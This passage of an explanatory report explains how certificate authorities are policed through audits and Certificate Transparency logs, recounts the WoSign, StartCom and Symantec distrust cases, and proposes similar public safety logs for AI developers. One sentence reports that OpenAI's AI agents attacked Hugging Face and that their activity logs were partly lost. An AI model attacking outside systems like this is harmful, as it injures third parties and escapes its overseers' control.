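# The distrust of Symantec, WoSign and StartCom as a precedent for sanctioning AI developers

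## How do browsers and public logs keep certificate authorities in check?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues digital certificates, the small signed files that a web browser uses to check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Browser makers decide which CAs their software will accept. Between 2016 and 2018 they stopped accepting certificates from WoSign, StartCom and Symantec, a step known as distrust. Public logs of certificates had helped to expose the rule-breaking that led to it. Symantec was the largest CA, and its certificates made up more than 30 per cent of the web's valid ones in 2015, according to Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava's *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*. The browser makers acted on their own authority, without a court or a regulator.

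Developers of the most capable AI systems publish rules for testing and safeguarding them, but nobody has settled what should happen to a developer found from its records to have fallen short of those rules. The certificate cases offer only a precedent because, as far as is publicly known, no log like the certificate logs binds AI developers. How far the precedent applies depends on how the certificate system works.

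### From request to browser check

Encryption on the web relies on pairs of keys. A site keeps one key private and gives the other, the public key, to every visitor. Only the holder of the private key can read what a visitor encrypts with the public one, so the encryption does not protect the visitor if the public key belongs to somebody else. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim that the public one is a bank's, and a browser that receives the key for the first time cannot tell whether the claim is true. So browsers rely on certificates, which are statements, signed by a CA, that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name.

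Suppose a shop wants to open a site at shop.example. Its administrator generates the two keys and sends the public one to a CA with a request for a certificate. The CA then checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually through a challenge such as sending a message to an address at the domain or asking the applicant to place a random code on the site. The check ends there for domain-validated certificates, the cheapest class. For an organisation-validated certificate, the CA also confirms which organisation runs the site, and for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate it looks further into the business. Browsers in the mid-2010s displayed EV sites more prominently than others.

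The CA then signs a certificate, a file that contains the domain name, the public key, the CA's name and the dates between which the certificate is valid. The CA chooses the start date, called the notBefore date, and nothing in the certificate proves that the CA signed it on that day.

When a customer visits the shop, the server sends the certificate and the browser checks the name, the dates and the signature. To check the signature, the browser follows a chain of certificates. The CA normally signs site owners' certificates with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed by a root certificate. The browser accepts the chain if it ends in a root that is in its root store, a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each run a root program, through which they decide which CAs to add to the list and which to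 keep. If the chain ends anywhere else, the customer sees a warning page. Site owners will not pay for certificates that produce warnings, so a CA outside the root stores can sell very few.

### Why any trusted CA can endanger any site

A root store is a list of CAs, and it usually does not restrict which sites each CA may vouch for. Any CA on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, and browsers will accept it even if the domain's owner has never heard of the CA. Choosing a careful CA gives the shop little protection, because an attacker can go to the least careful one. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes each of the hundreds of root CAs as a single point of failure.

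In July 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and forged certificates for many major websites, including Google's. Someone who has such a certificate and can intercept a user's connection to the real site can read traffic that the user believes is private. The major browser makers all stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of each other.

Incentives made this worse. A CA is paid by a site owner, who mostly wants the certificate quickly and cheaply, while a false certificate harms the users of some other site. One practitioner whom Grindal and his co-authors interviewed recalled that CAs issued certificates without any rules in the first ten years of the business.

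### Rules and auditors

CAs and browser makers had been meeting since 2005 in the CA/Browser Forum, an unincorporated association. After DigiNotar, they agreed on a common set of minimum rules, the Baseline Requirements. The first version dates from November 2011 and took effect on 1 July 2012, according to the revision table in CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The rules cover, among other things, how a CA must vet applicants, what a certificate may contain, when the CA must revoke it and what audits the CA must undergo. Issuing a certificate in breach of the rules is misissuance, even if nobody is harmed.

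A change to the rules needs the votes of two thirds of the CAs and a majority of the browser makers. The CAs can therefore block a change to the text, but not a browser maker's decisions about its own root store. In September 2019 Google put forward a ballot to shorten the life of certificates. All seven browser makers that took part voted for it, but only 35 per cent of the CAs did, and it failed. Apple then announced that it would impose a 13-month limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Grindal and colleagues take the episode as evidence of an imbalance of power that everyone in the Forum understands. The browser makers' power is also limited, because people may switch browsers if theirs refuses to open the sites they want. A browser maker that refuses a CA with many customers therefore risks losing users.

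Root programs rely on yearly audits to learn whether a CA keeps the rules. Auditors follow either WebTrust, which professional accounting bodies oversee, or a European scheme based on the standards of the telecommunications institute ETSI. Both turn the Forum's rules into criteria that an auditor can test. Ryan Hurst, who blogs about the certificate business, points out in Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* that nobody compels browser makers to rely on either scheme. Browser makers also make the final decision on which CAs stay in the root store. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* calls for audit periods that follow one another without gaps, and for each report within three months of the period's end.

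A CA that wants a place in the root store must produce a report from a qualified auditor, which the CA chooses and pays. This saves the root programs a good deal of money, but it also gives the auditor a reason to keep its client content. According to Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance*, auditors do not undergo any public audit that would make their performance easy to judge, and much depends on the diligence of the individuals who do the work and of the audit firm's local office. An audit report also arrives late, since it covers a period that has already ended.

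### Certificate Transparency, step by step

Certificate Transparency (CT) makes certificates public so that anyone can inspect them. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), written by three Google engineers, is the specification that browsers still follow. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) is its successor, but Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted the new version.

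Once the CA has checked the shop's domain, it creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and submits it to several logs. Under the specification, misissuing a precertificate counts the same as misissuing the certificate, so a CA cannot excuse a bad entry as a draft. Each log checks that the chain of signatures leads to a root on its list and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed and dated promise to include the certificate. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop. Each log's operator has a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours, to add the certificate to the log.

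A structure called a Merkle tree makes the log hard to rewrite unnoticed. It relies on a hash function, here SHA-256, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The log computes a hash for each entry d, then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and pairs of pairs, until a single hash is left at the top:

- entry: SHA-256(0x00 || d)
- pair: SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

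The sign || means "joined end to end", and the different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair as an entry. The operator signs the top hash and publishes it. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the top hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier hash could show that the log had changed. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. There are at most log₂ n of these, rounded up, which means at most three for a log of seven entries and 30 for a log of a billion. A second proof, at most one hash longer, shows that the current tree still contains an earlier tree unchanged.

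Monitors are programs that download every new log entry, check that existing entries have not been changed or removed, and search for particular domain names. Anyone may run one, and some firms do so as a service, alerting customers when a certificate for their domain appears. If the shop's owner gets an alert about a certificate that nobody at the shop requested, the owner can find the complete chain of signatures behind it in the log. The specification requires the complete chain so that a CA cannot escape blame by submitting a partial one. CT does not cover what the owner does next, which its designers left to "existing business mechanisms". Root programs can also check the logs, and Mozilla's *Certificate Transparency* lists better-informed decisions about which CAs to distrust among CT's benefits.

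An SCT is only the log's promise to include a certificate. Browsers check that the SCTs are present and genuine, but none of the major ones checks with the log that the certificate is there, partly because the query would reveal to the log's operator which sites a user visits. A dishonest operator could therefore issue an SCT and leave the certificate out. Treitz's formal analysis found that plain CT identifies the guilty party only on the assumption that the log is honest. Chrome removes that assumption with an extra check. For users who have opted in, it sends a sample of SCTs to a monitor at Google, which looks for the matching log entries.

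### What a log entry proves

A log entry proves that a certificate or its precertificate existed by a given time, and it shows which CA signed it. The time comes from the log, so outsiders can compare it with the notBefore date, which the CA chose. An entry much later than the notBefore date may mean that the CA backdated the certificate, which was one of the charges against WoSign, or only that somebody submitted an old certificate late.

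A certificate doesn't show whether the CA checked who controlled the domain, because one issued without any check can look identical to one issued after a careful check. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, states that "lies can also be recorded in logs" and that only the domain's owner can tell whether the CA misissued a certificate for it. Some breaches are visible in the certificate itself, such as a lifetime longer than the rules allow, but the evidence of the identity check is in the CA's internal records. The Baseline Requirements require the CA to record the time of every verification, and a 2026 ballot in the Forum, announced in *Voting Period Begins*, proposed adding the method used. In Unmitigated Risk's *Towards Greater Accountability*, Hurst proposes that CAs publish these records too, so that domain owners could see what checks were done before a certificate was issued.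 Tim Hollebeek, another member of the industry, replied that he had suggested almost the same thing some years before and that it "went nowhere".

CT also depends on certificates reaching the logs. The pressure on CAs to log them came from browser makers, who can program their browsers to refuse a certificate that lacks valid SCTs; the Baseline Requirements did not require logging. Many CAs disliked the added overhead, and the browser makers moved in stages because they feared breaking large numbers of sites. Chrome started with EV certificates, the smallest and most prestigious class, requiring them to be logged from 1 January 2015 (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). That year Chrome still accepted other certificates that CAs had not logged, so the public record of what CAs were issuing had large gaps just before the three cases reached a crisis. Today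 Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce CT, generally requiring two SCTs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

### Safety frameworks and safety logs

The nearest thing AI developers have to the Baseline Requirements is the safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes its own rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. A framework typically defines levels of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has reached them, and specifies what must happen if it has. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges its signatories to keep such a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish theirs and to justify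 any material change within thirty days. Developers can still amend their rules without anyone else's vote. Zhu compared successive versions and found that the developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes on a strict reading, and 30 per cent on a lenient one.

A safety log would be a public append-only record of a developer's safety tests, decisions and incidents. It might hold a dated fingerprint of the framework in force, a notice of each test filed before the test is run, the result, the reasons for releasing the model, and any incident afterwards. Filing in advance would make it harder to publish only the flattering tests, a risk that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to address. Some entries would have to be fingerprints only, because many safety details are legitimately confidential, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points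 out. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to the testing part of such a log. Sealed hardware runs a safety test, signs a statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log. *Right to History* (2026) borrows CT's design more directly, but to record the actions of AI agents rather than their developers' decisions. Even a full safety log would not show whether the developer's entries are true. A domain owner knows whether she asked for a certificate, but few people outside an AI company know which tests it ran or what its systems did, and the company's own files may be incomplete. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the logs of the agents' activity, according to Fortune (2026).

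## What did WoSign and StartCom do, and how were they punished?

WoSign, a Chinese CA, backdated certificates so that browsers would accept them after a ban took effect. It also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, and denied it. Mozilla, Apple and Google stopped accepting new certificates from both companies in late 2016, and Microsoft did the same a year later.

The investigation began on 17 August 2016, when the security team of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). A week later Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, described three incidents on Mozilla's public mailing list and asked for comments (Markham, 2016, *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*). Over the next month he, colleagues at Mozilla and Google,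 and volunteers examined WoSign's certificates.

### A ban that relied on the CA's own date

When a CA signs a certificate, it signs a hash of the contents. Many CAs had long computed this hash with SHA-1, which is older than SHA-256 and no longer secure. An attacker who can produce two files with the same hash can move a signature from one to the other. The Baseline Requirements therefore forbade CAs to sign certificates with SHA-1 from 1 January 2016, and CAs had known about this deadline since October 2014.

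Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a notBefore date on or after 1 January 2016. (Firefox did so only from August 2016, because Mozilla had to withdraw an earlier version of the check that broke websites.) But the CA sets the notBefore date itself, so it could sign a certificate in March 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it.

Some customers badly wanted such certificates, including payment companies whose old terminals could not handle SHA-256. In February 2016 one of these companies, Worldpay, asked the CA/Browser Forum for an exception covering eight certificates. The browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them, on the understanding that Symantec's next audit report would record the breach. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, attended the meeting where the Forum discussed the request, according to Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*.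 So WoSign had good reason to know that the browser makers took the ban seriously, and that a customer in difficulty could ask openly for an exception.

### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

CAs issue most certificates from templates, which leave recognisable traces. From May 2015, WoSign used a template for SHA-1 certificates that set every expiry to 00:00 China time on 30 December 2016. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a running list of the allegations, counts 939 such certificates. Nearly all had notBefore times within office hours on Chinese working days, with fewer at lunchtime, so employees had evidently approved them by hand. But 62 were dated Sunday 20 December 2015, with times spread across all 24 hours.

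For the dates to be true, WoSign's staff would have had to come in on a Sunday, work around the clock and approve an unprecedented number of these certificates. Mozilla considered it more plausible that WoSign had signed nearly all of the 62 in 2016, using software that replaced the date but not the time of day.

Six of the 62 contained harder evidence. They were EV certificates, and WoSign had put SCTs in them because Chrome would not otherwise give them the EV display. Since a CA adds the SCTs before it signs the final certificate, the signature cannot be older than the SCT inside. These are the dates of the six, converted to Chinese time from Mozilla's list:

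| notBefore date, written by WoSign | SCT date, written by the log | Gap in full days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2015, 20:02 | 31 December 2015, 18:20 | 10 |
| 20 December 2015, 11:40 | 31 December 2015, 18:24 | 11 |
| 20 December 2015, 15:49 | 31 December 2015, 18:30 | 11 |
| 20 December 2015, 04:37 | 4 January 2016, 18:11 | 15 |
| 20 December 2015, 16:29 | 5 January 2016, 13:52 | 15 |
| 20 December 2015, 15:48 | 18 January 2016, 13:33 | 28 |

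A slow connection to the logs could explain a gap of several hours. To test this, Mozilla compared the six certificates with all 898 EV certificates with SCTs that WoSign had ever issued. Most had a gap of less than three hours, and none outside the six had a gap of more than 51 hours. The longer gaps among the rest dated from 27 July 2016, when, according to WoSign, its connection to Google's logs had failed.

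Three of the six certificates have SCTs from the evening of 31 December, a few hours before the ban. WoSign had backdated those too, but the Baseline Requirements still allowed SHA-1 on that day, and Mozilla's policy discouraged backdating without forbidding it. The timestamps therefore prove backdating in six cases and a breach of the ban in three.

The evidence on the other 56 is indirect. Many had a twin, a SHA-256 certificate for the same domain with a date in 2016. The twin of one of the six has an SCT only 17 seconds later than the SHA-1 certificate's, and its notBefore date is the true one, 5 January. WoSign apparently issued the two together and falsified the date on the SHA-1 certificate. If it did the same with the pairs that lack SCTs, it kept breaking the ban until at least June 2016, though Mozilla called this only a possibility.

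Mozilla could make these comparisons because it had a large set of WoSign's certificates, many of them supplied by WoSign itself. WoSign (2016) reported on 16 September that it had sent the logs all 101,485 certificates it issued in 2015 and another 94,073 from the first half of 2016. Late logging cannot show when a CA signed a certificate, but it gave the investigators a record of WoSign's normal working habits, which made the Sunday certificates stand out.

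### A test, a payment company and a late admission

The most direct evidence about the false date came in June 2016, when a researcher at the security firm Computest was examining StartEncrypt, a StartCom service that issued certificates automatically. Each request contained a number that selected the issuer. By changing it from 2 to 1, he obtained two certificates from WoSign instead of StartCom, both signed with SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015. A working WoSign system was therefore still putting that date on certificates half a year later. WoSign first explained that 20 December was the day it had stopped using the code, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that it had issued SHA-1 certificates every day until 31 December.

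Mozilla then found the same date on certificates for Tyro, an Australian payment company that had always bought its certificates from other CAs. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016. GeoTrust, a Symantec brand, had issued a SHA-256 replacement in May, but on 8 June a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, signed by StartCom, appeared in the logs. Its notBefore date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom had closed its website for an upgrade.

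Mozilla thought StartCom had probably backdated the certificate after Tyro discovered in May that it could not get a SHA-1 certificate from GeoTrust without applying for an exception. If the date was genuine, Tyro had ordered six months early, just before Christmas, from an unfamiliar CA that was closed to the public, and had then left the certificate unused until the old one expired. The log entry proves only that the certificate existed by 8 June. But this certificate and a second one for Tyro each combined a serial number in WoSign's style, one of StartCom's older intermediates and the fixed expiry time of WoSign's SHA-1 template. Mozilla knew of no other StartCom certificate with that exact combination.

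In its September report, WoSign considered 64 suspect certificates and conceded eight. Two were the researcher's. WoSign said the other six were delayed orders that it had signed in advance, and that a bug had then sent them to the logs together with their SHA-256 replacements. It described nine more as ordinary certificates from the last days of December, and the remaining 47 as normal orders from customers who had come back later for a SHA-256 version. The bug might explain why some pairs of original and replacement certificates reached a log seconds apart, but not why the six delayed orders were all dated the same Sunday or why the other certificates shared that date.

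In October WoSign finally admitted that it had backdated 64 certificates, according to PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group. The admission covered the Tyro certificates, which Wang had approved.

The published totals differ because the parties counted different things at different times:

- An early version of Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* estimated "at least 60" and a later one "probably 67", give or take a few, without listing them.
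- The figure of 62 in Mozilla's investigation is the number of WoSign certificates dated 20 December. It includes the researcher's two, so WoSign had issued 60 of them intentionally.
- WoSign's September figure of 64 came from a list that somebody had posted anonymously.
- Its October figure of 64 probably consists of Mozilla's 62 and the two for Tyro.

The figure of 62 is the best one to use for WoSign's own certificates, because Mozilla explained how it arrived at it.

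### Flaws that the logs did not expose

GitHub's complaint went back to June 2015, when Stephen Schrauger applied to WoSign for a free certificate for a subdomain of his university's site. He also entered the university's main web address by mistake, and WoSign approved it without checking that he controlled it. He then used his personal page on GitHub to obtain certificates for GitHub itself. Anyone who had proved control of one domain could get a certificate for any other by adding it to the order. WoSign later counted 12 certificates issued this way and 21 issued through a related bug, which let people who controlled a subdomain get a certificate for the whole domain.

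WoSign caught the GitHub certificates the next day because GitHub was on its list of famous names. It revoked them but did not look for others. An unrelated update fixed the flaw two months later. The university's certificate was still valid when Schrauger wrote to Google about a year after his discovery. Only the domains' owners could have recognised such certificates in a log, and WoSign did not routinely log all its certificates until July 2016.

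Between January and April 2015, WoSign also let applicants for free certificates prove control of a site through any port (a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections), including high-numbered ones that an ordinary user of a shared computer can open. One researcher got a certificate for a university this way. Wang found 72 certificates that WoSign had checked through unusual ports. When a customer pointed out that his own was missing, Wang admitted that the system had not recorded the port and that he could not vouch for the list. An AI developer's safety log would have the same weakness if the developer had not recorded how it ran its tests.

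### The hidden purchase

Mozilla requires CAs to report a change of ownership. In *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, Markham (2016) used public company registers in Hong Kong, Britain and Israel to trace StartCom's sale to WoSign. In August 2015 two companies called StartCom CA Ltd appeared, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain. Around 1 November the 15 shareholders of the Israeli company that ran StartCom transferred all their shares to the British one. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one, and Wang was a director of all three.

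Mozilla had already asked about this, and on 23 February 2016 Wang replied that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. The next day he called the British company one of StartCom's shareholders, although it held every share. A few days later Eddy Nigg, who represented StartCom in public, wrote of a "long-standing business relationship" with WoSign. In September Wang was still describing two independent companies. When a former StartCom employee tried to draw attention to the sale, StartCom responded with legal threats. After the sale, the two firms also still voted separately on seven CA/Browser Forum ballots, although corporate affiliates may cast only one vote between them. Their votes did not decide any of these ballots.

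Wang answered Markham's findings by saying the transaction was not yet complete. WoSign then announced "an equity investment" in StartCom. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer who read the Israeli filings for Mozilla confirmed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015.

The registers showed who owned StartCom but not who ran its systems, so Mozilla went back to the certificates. WoSign's serial numbers now always began with a hexadecimal digit between 1 and 6. StartCom's new certificates had the same feature from 18 December 2015, the day it closed its website for the upgrade. Around that time, StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using WoSign's infrastructure or a copy of it, and the Tyro certificates persuaded it that the same management was directing misissuance at both companies.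 It therefore proposed the same penalty for both.

SecurityWeek reported that Qihoo 360, WoSign's largest shareholder, asked the browser makers to judge WoSign and StartCom separately and promised to split them. WoSign announced at the same time that Wang would step down as chief executive. The danger of separate treatment was that a group could let one subsidiary break the rules and keep a second one trusted, even if both used the same staff and machines. Mozilla compromised by imposing the same cut-off on both companies but offering StartCom a chance to regain trust sooner if it could prove its independence.

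### Mozilla's penalty

Before the evidence of backdating came out, WoSign had proposed a lighter sanction, under which it would issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China needed a trustworthy CA as much as its users elsewhere. The limit might have protected people who never visit Chinese sites, but everyone else would still have depended on a company that Mozilla thought unfit to be a CA.

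Kathleen Wilson, who had the final say on Mozilla's root store, set out a draft of the sanction on 13 October in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016). She wrote that WoSign had intentionally bent the rules and had continued to deceive Mozilla when asked directly. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) set out the final version on 24 October and also gave the "levels of deception" as the reason. It added that Mozilla could treat any other CA that deceived it to a similar degree in the same way. A CA that had admitted the same technical failings at once might have been punished less severely, though the flaw that let applicants add other people's domains was very serious.

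Firefox would refuse either company's certificates if their notBefore date was after 21 October 2016. Older certificates would keep working, except the backdated ones, which Mozilla blocked individually. Wilson's draft mentioned both 1 and 21 October. One participant in the discussion favoured the earlier date because WoSign had already stopped issuing its simplest certificates in September. Markham argued for the later one, so that certificates people had just bought would not fail within months.

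Mozilla was now relying on the date that WoSign had falsified. It acknowledged the problem and threatened to stop trusting all the roots of both companies, immediately and permanently, if anyone discovered further backdating, however they found it. That would have disabled every certificate their customers still had. The threat had some force because outsiders were now watching both companies' certificates closely, but a backdated certificate that never reached a log or a public website might have escaped notice. Browser makers have since begun using cut-offs based on log timestamps, which a CA cannot choose.

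Mozilla also planned to remove the old roots altogether. Under Wilson's draft, it would have waited until every old certificate had expired or been replaced, which could have taken about 39 months. Under the final decision, Mozilla could remove the roots at any time after March 2017, unless it accepted new roots from the companies and agreed a removal date with them.

Mozilla also sanctioned WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young Hong Kong, by no longer accepting its audits. Markham explained that the ban was permanent and applied to that office's work anywhere in the world, but not to other Ernst & Young offices. The office had failed to notice that most of WoSign's certificates had missing or incorrect policy identifiers. WoSign had also put an advertisement in 15,211 free certificates, and one of its servers appeared to be running software nearly five years old. Mozilla thought a competent auditor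 should have found such problems. It did not blame the auditor for everything, because a CA is supposed to disclose its own incidents, and WoSign had told its auditor about some problems but not the port flaw.

To return, WoSign had to apply with new roots, no earlier than 1 June 2017. Wilson, in *WoSign*, listed what it had to do first:

- publish a list of changes that would prevent future violations;
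- make the changes and prohibit, in its own published rules, backdating by more than one day;
- have an outside auditor confirm the changes;
- pass a full audit against the Baseline Requirements;
- pass a security audit of the systems that issued its certificates;
- put SCTs in every certificate, from at least one Google log and one log that neither Google nor, in principle, WoSign ran.

Mozilla had to approve the auditors, whereas a CA normally picks its own. StartCom could apply before June if it convinced the participants on Mozilla's mailing list that WoSign did not control StartCom's staff or software.

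### Apple, Google and Microsoft

Apple had no WoSign root in its store, but its devices accepted WoSign's certificates because two other CAs, StartCom and Comodo, had vouched for WoSign by signing certificates for it. According to Apple's *Lists of available trusted root certificates in watchOS*, the company first blocked a WoSign intermediate that issued free certificates, except for certificates that were in public logs by 19 September 2016. WoSign could not evade that cut-off with a false notBefore date. Apple's second step covered all WoSign and StartCom roots and relied on the notBefore date, which had to be earlier than 1 December 2016. Apple announced this step on 30 November, according to The SSL Store's *Root Programs Still Deciding the Fate of WoSign*.

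Google adopted Mozilla's cut-off of 21 October for Chrome but treated existing customers more harshly. Whalley announced on 31 October that Chrome 56 would accept an older certificate only if it met Chrome's rules on CT or belonged to one of a limited set of sites known to be customers of the two firms. He warned that some customers' certificates might stop working, and said that Chrome could not, for technical reasons, trust all the old certificates without leaving users exposed to further misissuance.

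Later versions of Chrome narrowed the exceptions, accepting old certificates only from a list of sites drawn from the million most visited. Google shortened this list over several releases, and site owners who had switched to another CA could ask to be removed early. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) gave site owners about two months' notice that Chrome 61, due in mid-September 2017, would drop the list and reject every certificate from either company. The phase-out took less than a year, although some of the certificates were not due to expire until late 2019.

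Microsoft acted last and most leniently. On 8 August 2017, it announced that Windows 10 would not trust new certificates from the two firms after 26 September, but would trust all existing ones until they expired (Microsoft, 2017). Its reasons included backdating, other misissuance and several breaches of the Baseline Requirements. For eleven months, WoSign could therefore sell new certificates that Windows accepted but Firefox did not. Few site owners probably wanted one, since they cannot choose which browsers their visitors use.

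### What became of the two companies

StartCom tried to regain browsers' trust and failed. In July 2017 a participant on Mozilla's mailing list posted links to ten certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements, all of which StartCom had issued from a new intermediate in the preceding months. On 17 November Xiaosheng Tan, who chaired StartCom's board, announced in *Termination of the certificates business of Startcom* (Tan, 2017) that the company would stop issuing certificates on 1 January 2018. He attributed the closure to comments and decisions by Mozilla's community, which other browser makers had followed. In a message to customers, reproduced by SANS Internet Storm Center, StartCom said it believed it had met the browsers' conditions. It promised to keep its revocation services running for two more years so that browsers could still check the certificates it had sold.

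WoSign lost its WebTrust seal in 2016, and Certum, a Polish CA that had vouched for one of its roots, withdrew its support. In July 2017, *WoSign new system passed Cure 53 system security audit* (Wu, 2017) reported that a newly built system had passed the security audit on Mozilla's list of requirements. Mozilla had approved the auditor, Cure53, and critics on the mailing list did not dispute the result. They complained that the published summary omitted the flaws Cure53 had found, and that WoSign had not yet provided a list of its changes, which was the first item on Mozilla's list.

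Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer who had worked on the original investigation, had read the full report and objected that the system as designed could not meet the Baseline Requirements. He said WoSign would have to change it so much that the audit would no longer apply. Wang replied that a system that had not issued a single certificate could hardly have broken the rules.

Wang now ran the company day to day as chief operating officer, and the post of chief executive was vacant. One participant took this as a strong sign that nothing had changed, since Wang had been responsible for most of the conduct that led to the ban. The company, by then renamed WoTrus, later described a new five-person compliance department with authority over everyone, including Wang, and software that checked each certificate before it was issued.

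WoTrus still had to pass the remaining audits and apply for new roots. Markham had closed Mozilla's file on the conditions as incomplete, to be reopened if the company reapplied, and it still has that status. Microsoft disabled the old WoSign and StartCom roots in Windows 10 with an update scheduled for 5 March 2019.

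## How did Symantec's penalties grow from extra logging to removal?

Google first penalised Symantec in October 2015, when it told the company to log all its new certificates. Fifteen months later the logs helped expose more misissued certificates, and Google and Mozilla eventually agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the last stage took effect in October 2018.

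### Test certificates for other people's domains

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a Symantec brand, issued an EV precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported that Google found it in the CT logs, which Chrome had required for EV certificates since January. Symantec said the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe that it had put users at risk.

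Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the domains' owners, five organisations that included Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". They shared these with the other root programs on 6 October. Six days later, after another internal audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

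The 2,458 certificates were less dangerous than the others because there was no real site to impersonate. The Baseline Requirements allowed most certificates of this kind until April 2014, and Symantec kept issuing them after the rule changed. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of charges against the company, dates the practice of issuing test certificates to 2009. Symantec gave two other causes. Its testers could use old tools to obtain certificates without any review, and the employees who checked applications sometimes skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. Symantec dismissed three people.

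Google announced its penalty on 28 October. Sleevi called it worrying that Symantec could not work out the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. From 1 June 2016, Google would expect every new Symantec certificate to comply with Chrome's CT policy, and Chrome might show a warning for any that did not. Sleevi thought logging Symantec's non-EV certificates might have revealed the problem sooner.

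Google also asked Symantec to explain in public why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and what had caused each breach of the rules. Symantec could keep its detailed plan of corrections confidential. Once it had made them, outside auditors were to test it against three WebTrust standards, and a separate security audit was to establish:

- whether the testing tool had ever exposed private keys to employees;
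- whether employees could have used the tool to get certificates for keys they controlled;
- whether Symantec's own audit records were safe from tampering.

Symantec maintained that no test certificate had left its network, but Mozilla pointed out that the one for google.com was in a public log.

This first penalty had very little effect on Symantec's customers because no existing certificate stopped working. Symantec passed the WebTrust assessments and sent the reports to the browser makers in September 2016. But it had retrained only its own staff, not the outside companies that were also issuing certificates in its name.

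### The CrossCert certificates

Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-management company SSLMate, had set up a web page to demonstrate a log monitor he had built. The page listed the certificates for example.com, a domain that ICANN, the internet's naming body, reserves for documentation. Ayer recalls in *Alum Adventures* that about six months later he noticed four odd new certificates from Symantec on the page. Three of them named a South Korean company, CrossCert, as the owner of the site. He searched the logs for similar certificates and found 104 more, almost 100 of them for an organisation called "test". ICANN confirmed that it had not authorised the ones for example.com, and on 19 January 2017 Ayer published his findings on Mozilla's mailing list.

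A week later Symantec (2017) traced 127 certificates to CrossCert, a registration authority, which is an outside company that checks identities on a CA's behalf. CrossCert had approved 21 of the certificates between 2010 and 2012 and the other 106 between July 2016 and January 2017. Twelve were for its own tests. Most of the rest came from a new service that let customers try a certificate before buying one. Only 31 were still active, and Symantec revoked them the day after Ayer's post.

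Symantec's software had flagged nearly all of the recent orders because they contained the word "test", but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings. Mozilla's community asked whether anyone at Symantec reviewed such overrides, and Symantec said no. CrossCert's auditor, Ernst & Young Korea, had given it a clean report for the year to June 2016, but the faulty certificates all fell outside that year. The auditor had also examined a sample of only 25.

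All 106 recent certificates were issued after 1 June 2016, when Chrome began requiring Symantec to log its certificates. That requirement was the first penalty, so it probably produced most of the evidence for the second.

### From 127 certificates to "at least 30,000"

On 23 March 2017 the Google Chrome team wrote that the initial 127 certificates had "expanded to include at least 30,000". Google got this number from Symantec's answers to two months of questions and from audit reports on Symantec's partners, not from another search of the logs.

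The first problem was that CrossCert had kept incomplete records of its verification calls. In February, Symantec conceded in a second set of answers (Symantec, 2017) that the files were deficient. Nobody could tell from them whether CrossCert had done its checks properly, even for certificates that looked normal. Symantec promised to revalidate every active certificate that CrossCert had approved, about 11,600 by its count.

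Three Latin American companies, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur, had the same power to approve certificates. Symantec gave them training and software, but it relied on yearly WebTrust audits to find out whether they followed the rules. Mozilla went through the audit reports and found that several were poor or incomplete:

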